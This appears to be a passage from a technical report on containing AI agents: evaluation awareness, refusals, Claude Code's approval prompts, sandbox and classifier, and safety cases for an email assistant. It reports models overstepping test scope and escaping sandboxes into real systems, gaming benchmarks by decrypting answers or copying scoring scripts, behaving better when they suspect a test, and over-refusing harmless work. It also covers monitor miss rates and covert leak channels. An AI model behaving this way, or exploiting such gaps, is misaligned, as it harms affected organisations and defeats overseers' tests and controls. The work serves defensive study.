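Failures were far more common in security tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations.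 A model assigned to break into systems may well treat boundaries differently from one that is editing code, so neither rate predicts the other. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default, a change to the interface that doesn't depend on the model having better judgment.

Isolation can fail as well. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test environment was a trusted component with a bug, and the only remaining protection, the models' own restraint, also failed. After this disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

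### When a model recognises a test

All these measurements rely on a model behaving the same in tests as in ordinary use. Under its constitution, Claude should do so, but there is growing evidence that it doesn't always.

To check whether awareness of being tested affects a model's choices, Anthropic uses an automated investigator to examine the model's internal activity during simulated conversations. A second model then scores how strongly any such awareness is tied to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the conversations with Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to suggest that the awareness had shaped a real decision, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Yet Opus 5 mentioned suspecting a test less often than earlier models did, so reading what a model writes isn't enough to detect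 these suspicions.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't say how behaviour changes as a result. One small experiment offers a clue. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a programming task with a tempting dishonest shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs. With one added sentence, which said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it did so in only 7 percent. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

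Peralice calls the results very tentative, since the experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task, but a drop from 34 to 7 percent is hard to dismiss. Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated on most of peralice's other traps, but it cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws. A model's good score on obvious traps may therefore not predict much about how it behaves on work that doesn't look like a trap.

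Models that recognise a test don't always behave better. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes how Opus 4.6 was supposed to find obscure facts on the web but instead worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

These results are about shortcuts, not resistance to injection. If a mailbox full of invented messages makes a model suspicious, attacks could succeed less often in the test than in a real mailbox. This bias is hard to measure because noticing that an email looks planted is also part of noticing an attack.

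### The cost in refused work

A cautious model refuses some harmless requests too. The Claude Code test includes 61 legitimate security requests, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. In the later card, Opus 5 helped with 99.7 percent of these and refused 83.6 percent of the malicious ones, while Sonnet 5 helped with 96.9 percent and refused 90.7 percent. Opus 5.5 went further than Opus 5, helping with the largest share of legitimate requests and refusing the smallest share of malicious ones among the models in its card. But the trade-off isn't fixed, since Mythos 5 refused as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 while helping with more of the legitimate ones, 99.0 percent.

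Models can lose much more useful work in unfamiliar settings. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the benchmark looked like an attack. If these refusals count as failures, its utility without added protection falls from 91.1 to about 42 percent. GPT-5.5 completed 66 percent inside the strictest version of CaMeL. On this benchmark, Fable 5 therefore lost more useful work to its caution than GPT-5.5 lost to a restrictive interface.

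Some of those refusals may have come from Fable 5's classifiers rather than the model's judgment. Anthropic says these safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests but act in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. On Gray Swan's injection benchmark, the safeguards passed 60 percent of Fable 5's runs to the older model. Software set up to hand blocked requests to this weaker model can still finish the task, but otherwise the user gets a refusal.

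## Claude Code: a general shell, a sandbox and automatic approval

Claude Code searches a project, edits its files, runs its tests and publishes the result, and it does much of this by writing shell commands. Shell commands can also do almost any kind of harm. Anthropic has kept the shell and added three kinds of check: a person who approves commands, a sandbox that the operating system enforces, and a classifier.

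### What a shell adds

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) describes a test in which agents had to order an iPad Pro through ServiceNow, a system that companies use for internal requests. One agent had 83 functions it could call. It found the iPad but had no function for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. Another agent, which had a terminal, first got the request format and several addresses wrong, then read the error messages and placed the order.

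Over 729 tasks on three business platforms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.7 percent with a terminal and 32.9 percent with function catalogs. The catalogs were free ones from the internet, and ServiceNow's lacked the functions needed for 210 of its 330 tasks. On the tasks the catalogs covered, the model completed 72.7 percent with the terminal and 51.6 percent with the catalogs. A catalog's function for creating a record might accept only a handful of fields where the platform accepts dozens.

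Bechard and colleagues then took away the shell and the files and gave the model a single function, `api_call(method, path, body, query)`, which sends any request to the platform. The model completed 73.5 percent of all tasks at about a quarter of the terminal's cost. Most of the shell's advantage on these tasks therefore came from its ability to express any request. That ability is also dangerous, because the function can delete whatever its credential can delete.

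Poor catalogs can't explain the whole difference. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, wrote 60 functions to suit the 174 tasks of TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm. They also used APEX-Agents, 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, with its own 20 functions. The table gives average scores, with partial credit. (Bash is a common shell.)

| Benchmark and model | Functions only | Programs that call the functions | Bash only | Bash and functions |
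|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 44.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% | 67.2% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 45.1% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 48.5% | 47.2% |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 39.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 45.5% |

Bash alone also used 19 to 72 percent fewer tokens than the functions. In the second column, the model could write loops and chain calls, roughly as TACIT's agents do, but could use nothing outside the catalog. Combining steps this way helped in only one of the four comparisons, so it explains little of bash's lead.

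The shell also let agents take shortcuts that the team hadn't intended. During development, some agents copied answers from the benchmark's public scoring scripts or read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of asking them. Mak and colleagues blocked the repository and encrypted the files before the runs they report.

### Where specialized tools do better

Weaker models often need functions for reading, searching and editing files as well as bash. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the smallest of three Nemotron models fixed 25.2 percent of a set of real software faults with both, but only 10.2 percent with bash alone, when it kept calling functions that no longer existed. The largest Nemotron did better with bash alone, fixing 69.4 percent against 65.8 percent with the functions, at less than half the cost. Removing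 the functions lowered Mistral Medium 3.5's score by 23.2 points on the software faults but raised it by 6.7 points on command-line tasks. Both versions had bash, so the functions only added convenience, and these results don't show how removing the shell would affect performance.

The kind of data matters too. In *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, Goyal (2026) had agents answer questions about software issues and proposed code changes. An agent that queried a database in SQL got every answer right, while one that searched the same data as files with bash got 52.7 percent right at 6.5 times the cost. Some of that gap came from slow file lookups and mistakes in the answer key, and it narrowed once the testers fixed them. An agent with both tools checked its SQL results against the files and was the most reliable. Because SQL is also a general language, this supports using a better-suited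 general tool more than it supports using a narrow one.

Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* reports the opposite result for a data-analysis agent. After the company replaced 17 tools with a shell and an SQL function, the agent answered all five test questions instead of four and was 3.5 times as fast. Five questions are too few to prove much, and Vercel says the change worked only because its data was already well documented.

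Specialized tools have a clearer lead over web browsers. In *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025), agents that received the right functions for each task scored 13.79 points higher than agents with a text browser, at 54 percent lower cost. The lead shrank to 5.39 points when agents had to find the functions themselves among more than 18,000. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) compared several sets of tools in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and found significant differences in cost but not in success rates.

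Replacing the shell with a catalog can lower a strong model's score on varied work by about 5 to 40 points. An operator who won't accept that loss has to make the shell itself safer.

### Asking a person

According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, Claude Code at launch could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file or running a command, apart from a few harmless commands. This fixed rule decided which actions needed a person's review, the third of the four places where an action can fail. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this seemed workable because most users were developers who could read and judge a shell command.

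Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Users saw so many requests that they stopped reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 percent. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they are shown something worth reading.

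An experiment in the August post gives stronger evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and during each session replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code and may have cared less than an owner would. Even so, a safeguard that misses about six of every seven obvious dangers provides little protection.

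Auto mode, the classifier described below, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0 percent. Tired human reviewers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6 percent.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, 5 percent of active command-line users had a standing rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules that Anthropic considers nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Writing careful rules is slow. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health describes compiling lists of approved commands by hand and still seeing rejections when the agent used piped commands, which pass one program's output to another.

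### Limiting effects instead of commands

In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox that lets Claude's commands change files only inside the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses, through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes this as setting boundaries in advance instead of asking about each command.

Suppose Claude writes a 200-line cleanup script with a mistake in a file path that would make it delete files outside the project. A reviewer would have to find the mistake by reading the script. With the sandbox, the operating system blocks the deletion when the script attempts it, so nothing needs to interpret the script beforehand. The limits also cover every program that a command starts. The sandbox is a fixed rule, the second of the four places, and it makes some effects inexpressible while leaving the whole command language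 available. Microsoft's separate virtual machines do the same for its operations agent.

Within Anthropic, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 percent, since commands that stay inside the limits no longer need approval. That figure doesn't measure completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much the limits reduce the agent's usefulness. The experiment by Mak and colleagues gives more direct evidence. On APEX-Agents, their shell ran with restricted file access, hidden environment variables and limits on execution, and it still beat the catalog of narrow, unconfined functions by 4.8 to 7.4 points.

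Bechard and colleagues similarly consider lists of permitted commands a weak security control, because a program that sends web requests can make any request its credential allows. They propose limiting the credential and network access instead, but they didn't do this in their own test setup and ran no attacks.

Anthropic calls the sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs, and work that requires the network or the rest of the machine can't be done in full isolation. Even inside the sandbox, Claude can ruin uncommitted work in the project folder or misuse an approved service. Anthropic now treats each approved address as a capability, because approving an address permits every function the service offers there. If PocketOS had used such a sandbox and left its hosting company off the list of approved addresses, the deletion would have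 failed. But a team whose agent deploys software to that host has to put it on the list, and the sandbox would then allow the deletion.

Claude Code also notifies the user when a command needs something outside the sandbox, and the user can allow it. This returns the decision to someone who has been approving requests all day. Claude Cowork is an agent for office workers, who may not be able to judge a shell command, so Anthropic originally ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception.

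### Auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of the remaining prompts with a classifier, a second Claude model that decides whether an action may run. Anthropic describes the order of checks:

1. Tools that can only read or search go ahead, as do actions that match the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
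3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a second stage reasons through the same information and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations or tool results, where an attacker's text would usually arrive. The classifier would therefore never have received Opus 5's argument that its rule about web pages couldn't be meant literally. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

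All of this belongs to the third place, except the fixed rules that let some actions skip the classifier. Even what Anthropic calls "hard denies" belong to the third place. These are categories of action the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. The policy is absolute, but a learned model still has to recognize when an action falls under it. A separate scan of incoming text belongs to the fourth place, because it adds a warning to what Claude reads and leaves Claude to act on it.

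Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It blocked 0.4 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of the 52 cases. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

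For 1,000 actions of which D are dangerous, the expected numbers are

dangerous actions that run = 0.17 × D

safe actions blocked = 0.004 × (1,000 − D).

Anthropic doesn't give a value for D in ordinary use, so the first column here is an assumption.

| Dangerous actions in 1,000 | Dangerous actions that run | Dangerous actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 4.0 |
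| 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 17 | 83 | 3.6 |

If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten dangerous actions runs is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84 percent. The first stage alone would let through only 0.7 of the ten on average, but it would also block 84 safe actions. Adding the second stage removes about 80 of those false alarms and lets through one more dangerous action. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about five of every six blocks are false alarms.

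The 17 percent is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9 to 30 percent. The sample also includes only cases that somebody noticed. D depends on the model's trained judgment, so a more careful model reduces the number of misses even if the classifier stays the same.

A sandbox can block dangerous actions that the classifier misses. Suppose six of the ten dangerous actions would have to change a file outside the project or contact an unapproved address. The sandbox would stop all six unless someone granted an exception. Of the remaining four, the classifier would miss an average of 0.17 × 4, or about 0.7.

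Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. In support of the change, it re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the work they were doing, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers. The safety company Apollo Research also attacked the classifier with invented cases, and changes made in response reduced the classifier's miss rate on those cases from 12 to 7 percent.

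### Brooker's fixed boundary

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells tools for confining agents, would not accept a miss rate of 7 or 17 percent. In *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026), he argues that control over an agent's actions has to be deterministic, exact and outside the agent. He writes that better prompts and training help an agent succeed at its task but can't make it safe, because people use agents for their ability to find solutions that nobody planned.

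His example is an agent that issues refunds. A gateway outside the agent permits one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. Total refunds can then never exceed

price₁ + price₂ + … + priceₙ

for the n orders, whatever the model has read or decided. The table for auto mode contains only expected numbers and offers no such maximum.

The maximum depends on how well the rule is written. The sample policy that Brooker prints checks who is calling and that the amount is under 500, but it doesn't count refunds. On its own, it would let 1,000 calls pay out almost 500,000. Neither rule can limit refunds to the customers who deserve them. Rules miss more of the harm a coding agent can do, because the agent is supposed to change the program and nobody can write an exact rule for which changes are harmful.

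Anthropic largely agrees with him. It advises developers to contain the agent through its environment first and steer the model second, and it describes auto mode as a layer within a sandbox, not as a substitute for one. Its products don't quite follow that order, since users had to turn on Claude Code's sandbox themselves at launch, while auto mode is now on by default.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice seems at odds with the finding that testers caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. It makes more sense if such reviews are rare, because a developer who sees one production change a day may read it as carefully as users read plans.

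## A safety case for an email agent: combining the two kinds of evidence

A company that combines a narrow interface, a guard model and a well-trained agent still has to decide whether the result is safe enough to use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power justify such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The same reasoning works for an email assistant, though it can do much less harm.

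The method has six steps. The developer describes the whole system and its setting, lists the outcomes that would be unacceptable, and justifies any assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders can't alter the software. The developer then divides the system into parts, estimates the risk from each part alone, and finally estimates the risk from the parts acting together.

### Four kinds of argument

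Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** The robber is an infant. The AI couldn't cause the harm even without restrictions.
- **Control:** The robber is in jail. The AI might be able to cause the harm, but the developer's restrictions prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** The robber doesn't steal. The AI could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended.
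- **Deference:** The head of the security service says the diamond is safe. A credible AI adviser vouches for the system.

An argument that the interface prevents harm is a control argument rather than an inability argument, because the model could do the harm if it had the means. Any model good enough to answer a user's mail could also forward the archive to a stranger if it had a shell and the password, but a deployment that offers only `reply(thread, body)` gives it no way to. To show inability, developers train the model to attempt the harmful task and check that it still fails, whereas to show that an interface prevents the harm, they examine the software around the model. The interface argument no longer holds once someone gives the same model another tool.

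The closest example in Clymer and colleagues is isolation, which requires showing that the AI can affect the world only through a few intended channels and that it can't cause an unacceptable outcome through them. They rate isolation as practical and potentially very strong, but poorly suited to highly capable systems, because most useful work involves interacting with the world. The first claim holds for the email assistant, but the second doesn't, because a reply to a permitted person can still do harm. To address that harm, the developer needs further controls or a trustworthiness argument.

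A trustworthiness argument also has two parts. The model has to behave well in rigorous tests designed to make it misbehave, and the developer has to give reasons to expect that it will keep doing so in use. Clymer and colleagues see two main obstacles to the second part. Some dangerous inputs are so rare that tests never include them, and real use may differ from the tests, for example because attackers try harder than the testers did. The second obstacle is greater if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

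A later template, presented in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), explicitly covers tool access. The paper reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims that developers make. One category, claims that a system is safe because of limits on what it can do, is divided into two types. Control-based claims include "System X can execute only whitelisted tools within its isolated environment", while intrinsic claims rely on the model's own knowledge or dispositions. If a filter around the model produces the refusals, the claim counts as control-based. This rule is useful for the email assistant because a single record of blocked attacks may mix refusals by the model with refusals by the software.

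### From hazards to rules

A safety case is only as good as its list of unacceptable outcomes. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) draws up this list with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields. Analysts use STPA to find harm that arises from how parts interact, even when no part has failed.

Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change events and send email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the colleague. There is no attacker, and each tool works correctly.

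The analysis goes from people to rules in five steps:

1. List everyone the agent affects, including people who don't use it. Here they are the user and the other people at the meeting.
2. List what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the others value prompt notice of changes.
3. Turn each value into a loss, such as the exposure of private information or late notice of a change.
4. Find the behaviour that could cause each loss, and write a requirement against it. For example, notices must leave out personal reasons unless the user has authorised them.
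5. Rewrite each requirement as a rule that a program can check. Every email must exclude data that is private from its recipient, and every change to an event must be followed at once by one email to each participant.

The rule about notifying participants is an obligation, and narrowing the actions an agent can express won't make it do something it has neglected. Doshi and colleagues therefore use four types of rule. A blocklist forbids some sequences of actions or flows of data, a "mustlist" requires others, an allowlist lets safe ones go ahead without asking the user, and a confirmation rule requires the user's approval for the rest.

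The team checked the design with Alloy, a program that searches a mathematical model of a system for sequences of steps that violate a stated requirement. Without the design's rules, Alloy quickly found a sequence that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell everyone. Alloy searched every sequence up to a fixed length, but only in the model. The team hadn't yet built the software to enforce the rules. The result also depends on correct labels, because the rules would permit the leak if a calendar tool marked the medical appointment as public.

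### The hazards of an assistant that can only reply

The email assistant can affect the user, the employer, people who write to the user, and anyone whose details appear in the mailbox. In this example, it can search the whole mailbox but can write only through `reply`, in plain text without attachments. The table lists the main hazards. "Removed" means the action is inexpressible as long as the trusted components work.

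| Harmful behaviour | With `reply` alone | What deals with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to someone outside the issued threads | Removed | |
| Deletes mail, changes settings or runs commands | Removed | |
| Answers in the wrong thread | Possible | Rule: issue a handle only for the thread in hand |
| Sends hundreds of replies | Possible | Rule: one reply for each incoming message |
| Leaves an urgent message unanswered | Possible | Rule: alert the user after a set time |
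| Reveals the contents of other mail | Possible | Rule and review |
| Reveals earlier messages to someone who has just joined the thread | Possible | Rule and review |
| Agrees to a payment, price or deadline | Possible | Review if a filter notices it, otherwise judgment |
| Gives a false or misleading answer | Possible | Judgment |

The handle can't prevent the leak of other mail, so this risk deserves the most attention. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a similar case in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*. A coding agent uploads status reports to an approved service, and a hidden instruction tells it to add a secret. A check on the destination let the secret through. A filter that looked for whole lines of the secret file missed the secret when the agent sent the value without its label. They conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization", and this also applies to `reply`.

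A program can record which messages the assistant opened, even though it can't reliably recognise every private fact in a reply. Suppose each task starts with an empty memory and the assistant sees only the thread it is answering. If it opens anything else, the software won't send the reply until the user approves the text. An unreviewed reply then can't contain the contents of other mail, because the model hasn't read any. As with ChainCaps, encoding the secret doesn't help the attacker.

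The user has to approve every reply that draws on other mail, including harmless ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that approval requests name the actual effect, such as sending this email to these recipients with this attachment, instead of asking "continue?". For the email assistant, the request would show the recipients, the full text with any non-printing characters removed, and the other messages that the assistant opened. Even so, the safety case should use the measured rate at which users catch unsafe replies, rather than assume that review always works.

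With these rules in place, only the model's judgment can prevent misleading answers and commitments that the filter misses. The model also has to decide what belongs in a reply within the same thread. For example, a supplier may ask for the lowest price the user would accept, which a colleague may have mentioned three messages earlier, before the supplier joined. If the supplier joined long ago, no rule in the table stops the agent from revealing that price.

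### Adding the two chances of failure

Let H be the event that one exposure to an attack ends in harm, and let E be the event that enforcement fails during it, meaning that the software permits something its rules forbid. Harm happens either when enforcement fails or when it holds, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) ≤ P(E) + P(H and not E).

In words,

P(harm) ≤ P(enforcement fails) + P(harmful residual action while enforcement holds).

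The two sides can differ because some failures of enforcement do no harm. The sum doesn't assume that the failures are independent. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle for agents with three layers of protection, all of which have to work. If the layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the system is safe with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

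The two terms need different evidence:

| | Enforcement fails | Harmful residual action |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Code review, model checking, tests with forged and expired handles | Attack tests on the whole agent, measured review, monitoring in use |
| After a change of model | Mostly still valid | Must be collected again |
| After a change of tools | Must be collected again | Must be collected again |

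The most informative way to test the first term is to replace the model with a program that an attacker controls and let the attacker call the interface in any way. If the program does something the rules forbid, enforcement has failed. Anything it can do within the rules is a residual action, so the test also shows how much the safety case relies on the model's judgment.

*Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents under fixed policies. According to the paper, enforcing those policies depends on the policy settings, the tool descriptions, the host program and the operating system. For the email assistant, the developer would add the mail server and the program that turns a handle into a list of recipients.

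The first term is hard to estimate because failures caused by the same bug aren't independent across emails. Suppose reviewers think there is a 1 percent chance that the lookup program has an exploitable flaw and that, if it does, an attack not aimed at the flaw would trigger it one time in 100. P(E) is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. If attackers learn of the flaw, the second factor rises to nearly 1 and P(E) to nearly 1 percent. That 1 percent reflects the reviewers' uncertainty about whether the flaw exists, not the share of attacks that would work.

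The same test result can provide either kind of evidence. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two defences on 30 malicious scenarios. One was a gate that ran risky tools only if the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and the other was a prompt that told the model to ignore instructions in outside content. No attack succeeded against either defence, even when the attacker adapted. In the adaptive attacks, the model behind the gate proposed the attacker's action 53.3 percent of the time, and the gate blocked every attempt. The model with the prompt proposed it 36.7 percent of the time, often with essential details missing, and there was no other defence to block it.

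The gate's result of zero is evidence about enforcement and should hold if the model changes, while the prompt's zero describes how one model responded to one set of attacks. The prompt also stopped the agent from completing any of the 20 harmless tasks. The percentages may not apply elsewhere, because this was a small study by one author, mainly of one model, but the distinction between enforcement and a model's behavior still applies.

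### What 949 clean tests establish

Suppose the developer runs the assistant through AgentDojo's 949 attacked tasks and no attack succeeds. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they had not yet seen it. For 949 trials, the bound is 3/949, or about 0.32 percent. The developer multiplies this bound by the number of exposures to get a number of failures, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026)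 does with measured failure rates. At 10,000 similar exposures a day, seeing no failures in 949 trials is still compatible with about 32 failures a day.

The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. The developer would need about 30,000 failure-free trials to bring the bound down to one failure a day, and about 11 million to bring it down to one a year.

An exposure means an attacked task, because every trial contained an attack. If one message in 100 carries an attack, 10,000 messages a day bring 100 exposures, and at the bound the agent would fail about once every three days. With the earlier guess of 0.01 percent for enforcement, the total for one exposure is about 0.33 percent, nearly all from the residual actions. Removing a residual action, or sending it to a competent reviewer, could therefore lower the total much more than making the lookup program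 ten times as reliable, which would barely change it.

The 0.32 percent bound is too optimistic for this assistant, partly because it includes tasks from other settings. According to *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, only 560 of the 949 tasks come from AgentDojo's office workspace, the setting that includes email. The others involve banking, travel and Slack. With the workspace tasks alone, the bound is 0.54 percent, or 54 failures a day.

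The trials aren't independent either, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) states the rule only for independent trials. AgentDojo's 949 cases reuse the same 97 user tasks and a smaller set of attackers' goals. If they were only as informative as 97 independent trials, the bound would be about 3 percent, or roughly 310 failures a day. The right bound is probably between that and the one for 949 independent trials, but nobody can calculate it from the test results alone.

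The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. *SecOPD* used a single attack template supplied with AgentDojo for all 949 cases. The calculation treats the trials as a random sample of what the assistant will face, but attackers choose what to send. More runs of the same attacks would lower the bound without making the assistant safer against new ones.

Finally, a count of zero failures is only as reliable as the check that detects them. In one experiment, Singh and Srinivasa found three leaks that their automatic check had missed because the agent had encoded the secret.

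The developer can also limit how many failures follow the first one. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer who shuts the system down as soon as anyone catches a serious attempt. They analyse an AI that acts on its own, but the arithmetic also fits hijacked replies. If each attempt either succeeds or is caught, the chance that one succeeds before the first is caught is

P(succeeds) / [P(succeeds) + P(caught)].

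If monitoring catches 90 percent of harmful replies before they leave, this chance is 10 percent. Without the shutdown, 32 attempts a day would lead to about three leaks a day. But the formula assumes that attempts are independent, and an attacker who gets through once learns how to do it again. An attacker could also trigger a shutdown on purpose, and the office would lose its assistant.

### Safeguards that fail together

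The sum of the two terms is valid even when failures are related, but a developer often estimates the second term by multiplying the safeguards' failure rates. Suppose the model obeys 1 percent of attacks, and a guard model misses 5 percent of harmful replies. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 0.01 × 0.05 of attacks, or 5 in 10,000. If every attack that gets past the model also gets past the guard, both fail in 100 in 10,000, and the guard adds no protection even though it catches 95 percent of harmful replies when tested alone.

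Such common-cause failures are likely when both safeguards are language models. Clymer and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and that a single text may hijack the agent and disable its monitors at once. They suggest training the monitors on different data and testing whether their mistakes still coincide. Bensalem and colleagues add that even different models share much of their training data and examine the same plan. Anthropic's auto mode removes one shared cause by keeping tool results away from its classifier. A guard for the email assistant could similarly check the draft without seeing the incoming message, but it would then be worse at judging whether the draft answers the question.

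Fixed rules and reviewers can also fail for the same reason. In the worked example, the software uses the record of opened messages to decide which replies need approval. If the program that keeps this record stops working and reports an empty list, the assistant can send private text without review. Anyone who later checks the same record for leaks will find nothing wrong. The software should therefore stop if the record is missing.

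People can be a common cause too. If the same team writes the list of hazards, the rules and the tests, a hazard they overlook will be missing from all three. Clymer and colleagues recommend that a separate group write a "risk case" arguing that the system is unsafe, and that evaluators read it alongside the safety case.

### Channels nobody listed and tools added later

We can rely on the word "removed" in the table of hazards only if the list of channels is complete. Suppose the mail program automatically sends a receipt when the assistant opens a message. An attacker could send eight messages, and a hijacked assistant could open some and leave the others. The pattern of receipts would reveal eight bits of information without any call to `reply`. The rule about opened messages wouldn't prevent this, because it restricts only what the assistant may send.

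Yin reports a gap of this kind. The gate and a second check on the details of each call stopped every attack in the main experiment. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, 0.5 percent of attacks still succeeded because the design didn't cover a gap involving passwords. More runs of the main experiment wouldn't have revealed it.

An interface may also grow after the evaluators have approved it. If someone adds an attachment field to `reply`, the assistant can send whole files, which neither the list of hazards nor the 949 tests covered. A `cc` field would bring back the hazard that the handle removed. The interface can widen even without a code change. If the software looks up the recipients only when it sends the reply, adding an outsider to a thread lets the assistant write to that person.

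Lee and colleagues list expanded tool access among the changes that invalidate old evidence, and they want every safety case to name the changes that require a new review. At most about a tenth of the studies they examined connected the claims to monitoring after release. For the email assistant, the changes that require a new review should include a new tool or field, a new model, a new source of mail and any change to how the software finds recipients.

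A setting can also become unsafe because the model has changed. The agents that went beyond the scope of their tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used open internet access, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute was too slow to reconsider whether this access was still an acceptable risk.

### Whether judgment may count as evidence

Some engineers would give the model's judgment no weight in a safety case. Brooker wants control over an agent to be exact and outside the agent. Doshi and colleagues argue that even an unlikely leak of medical records or customer data may be unacceptable, and that a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once. They would accept a less useful agent to get a guarantee. AISI similarly concludes from its incident that good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

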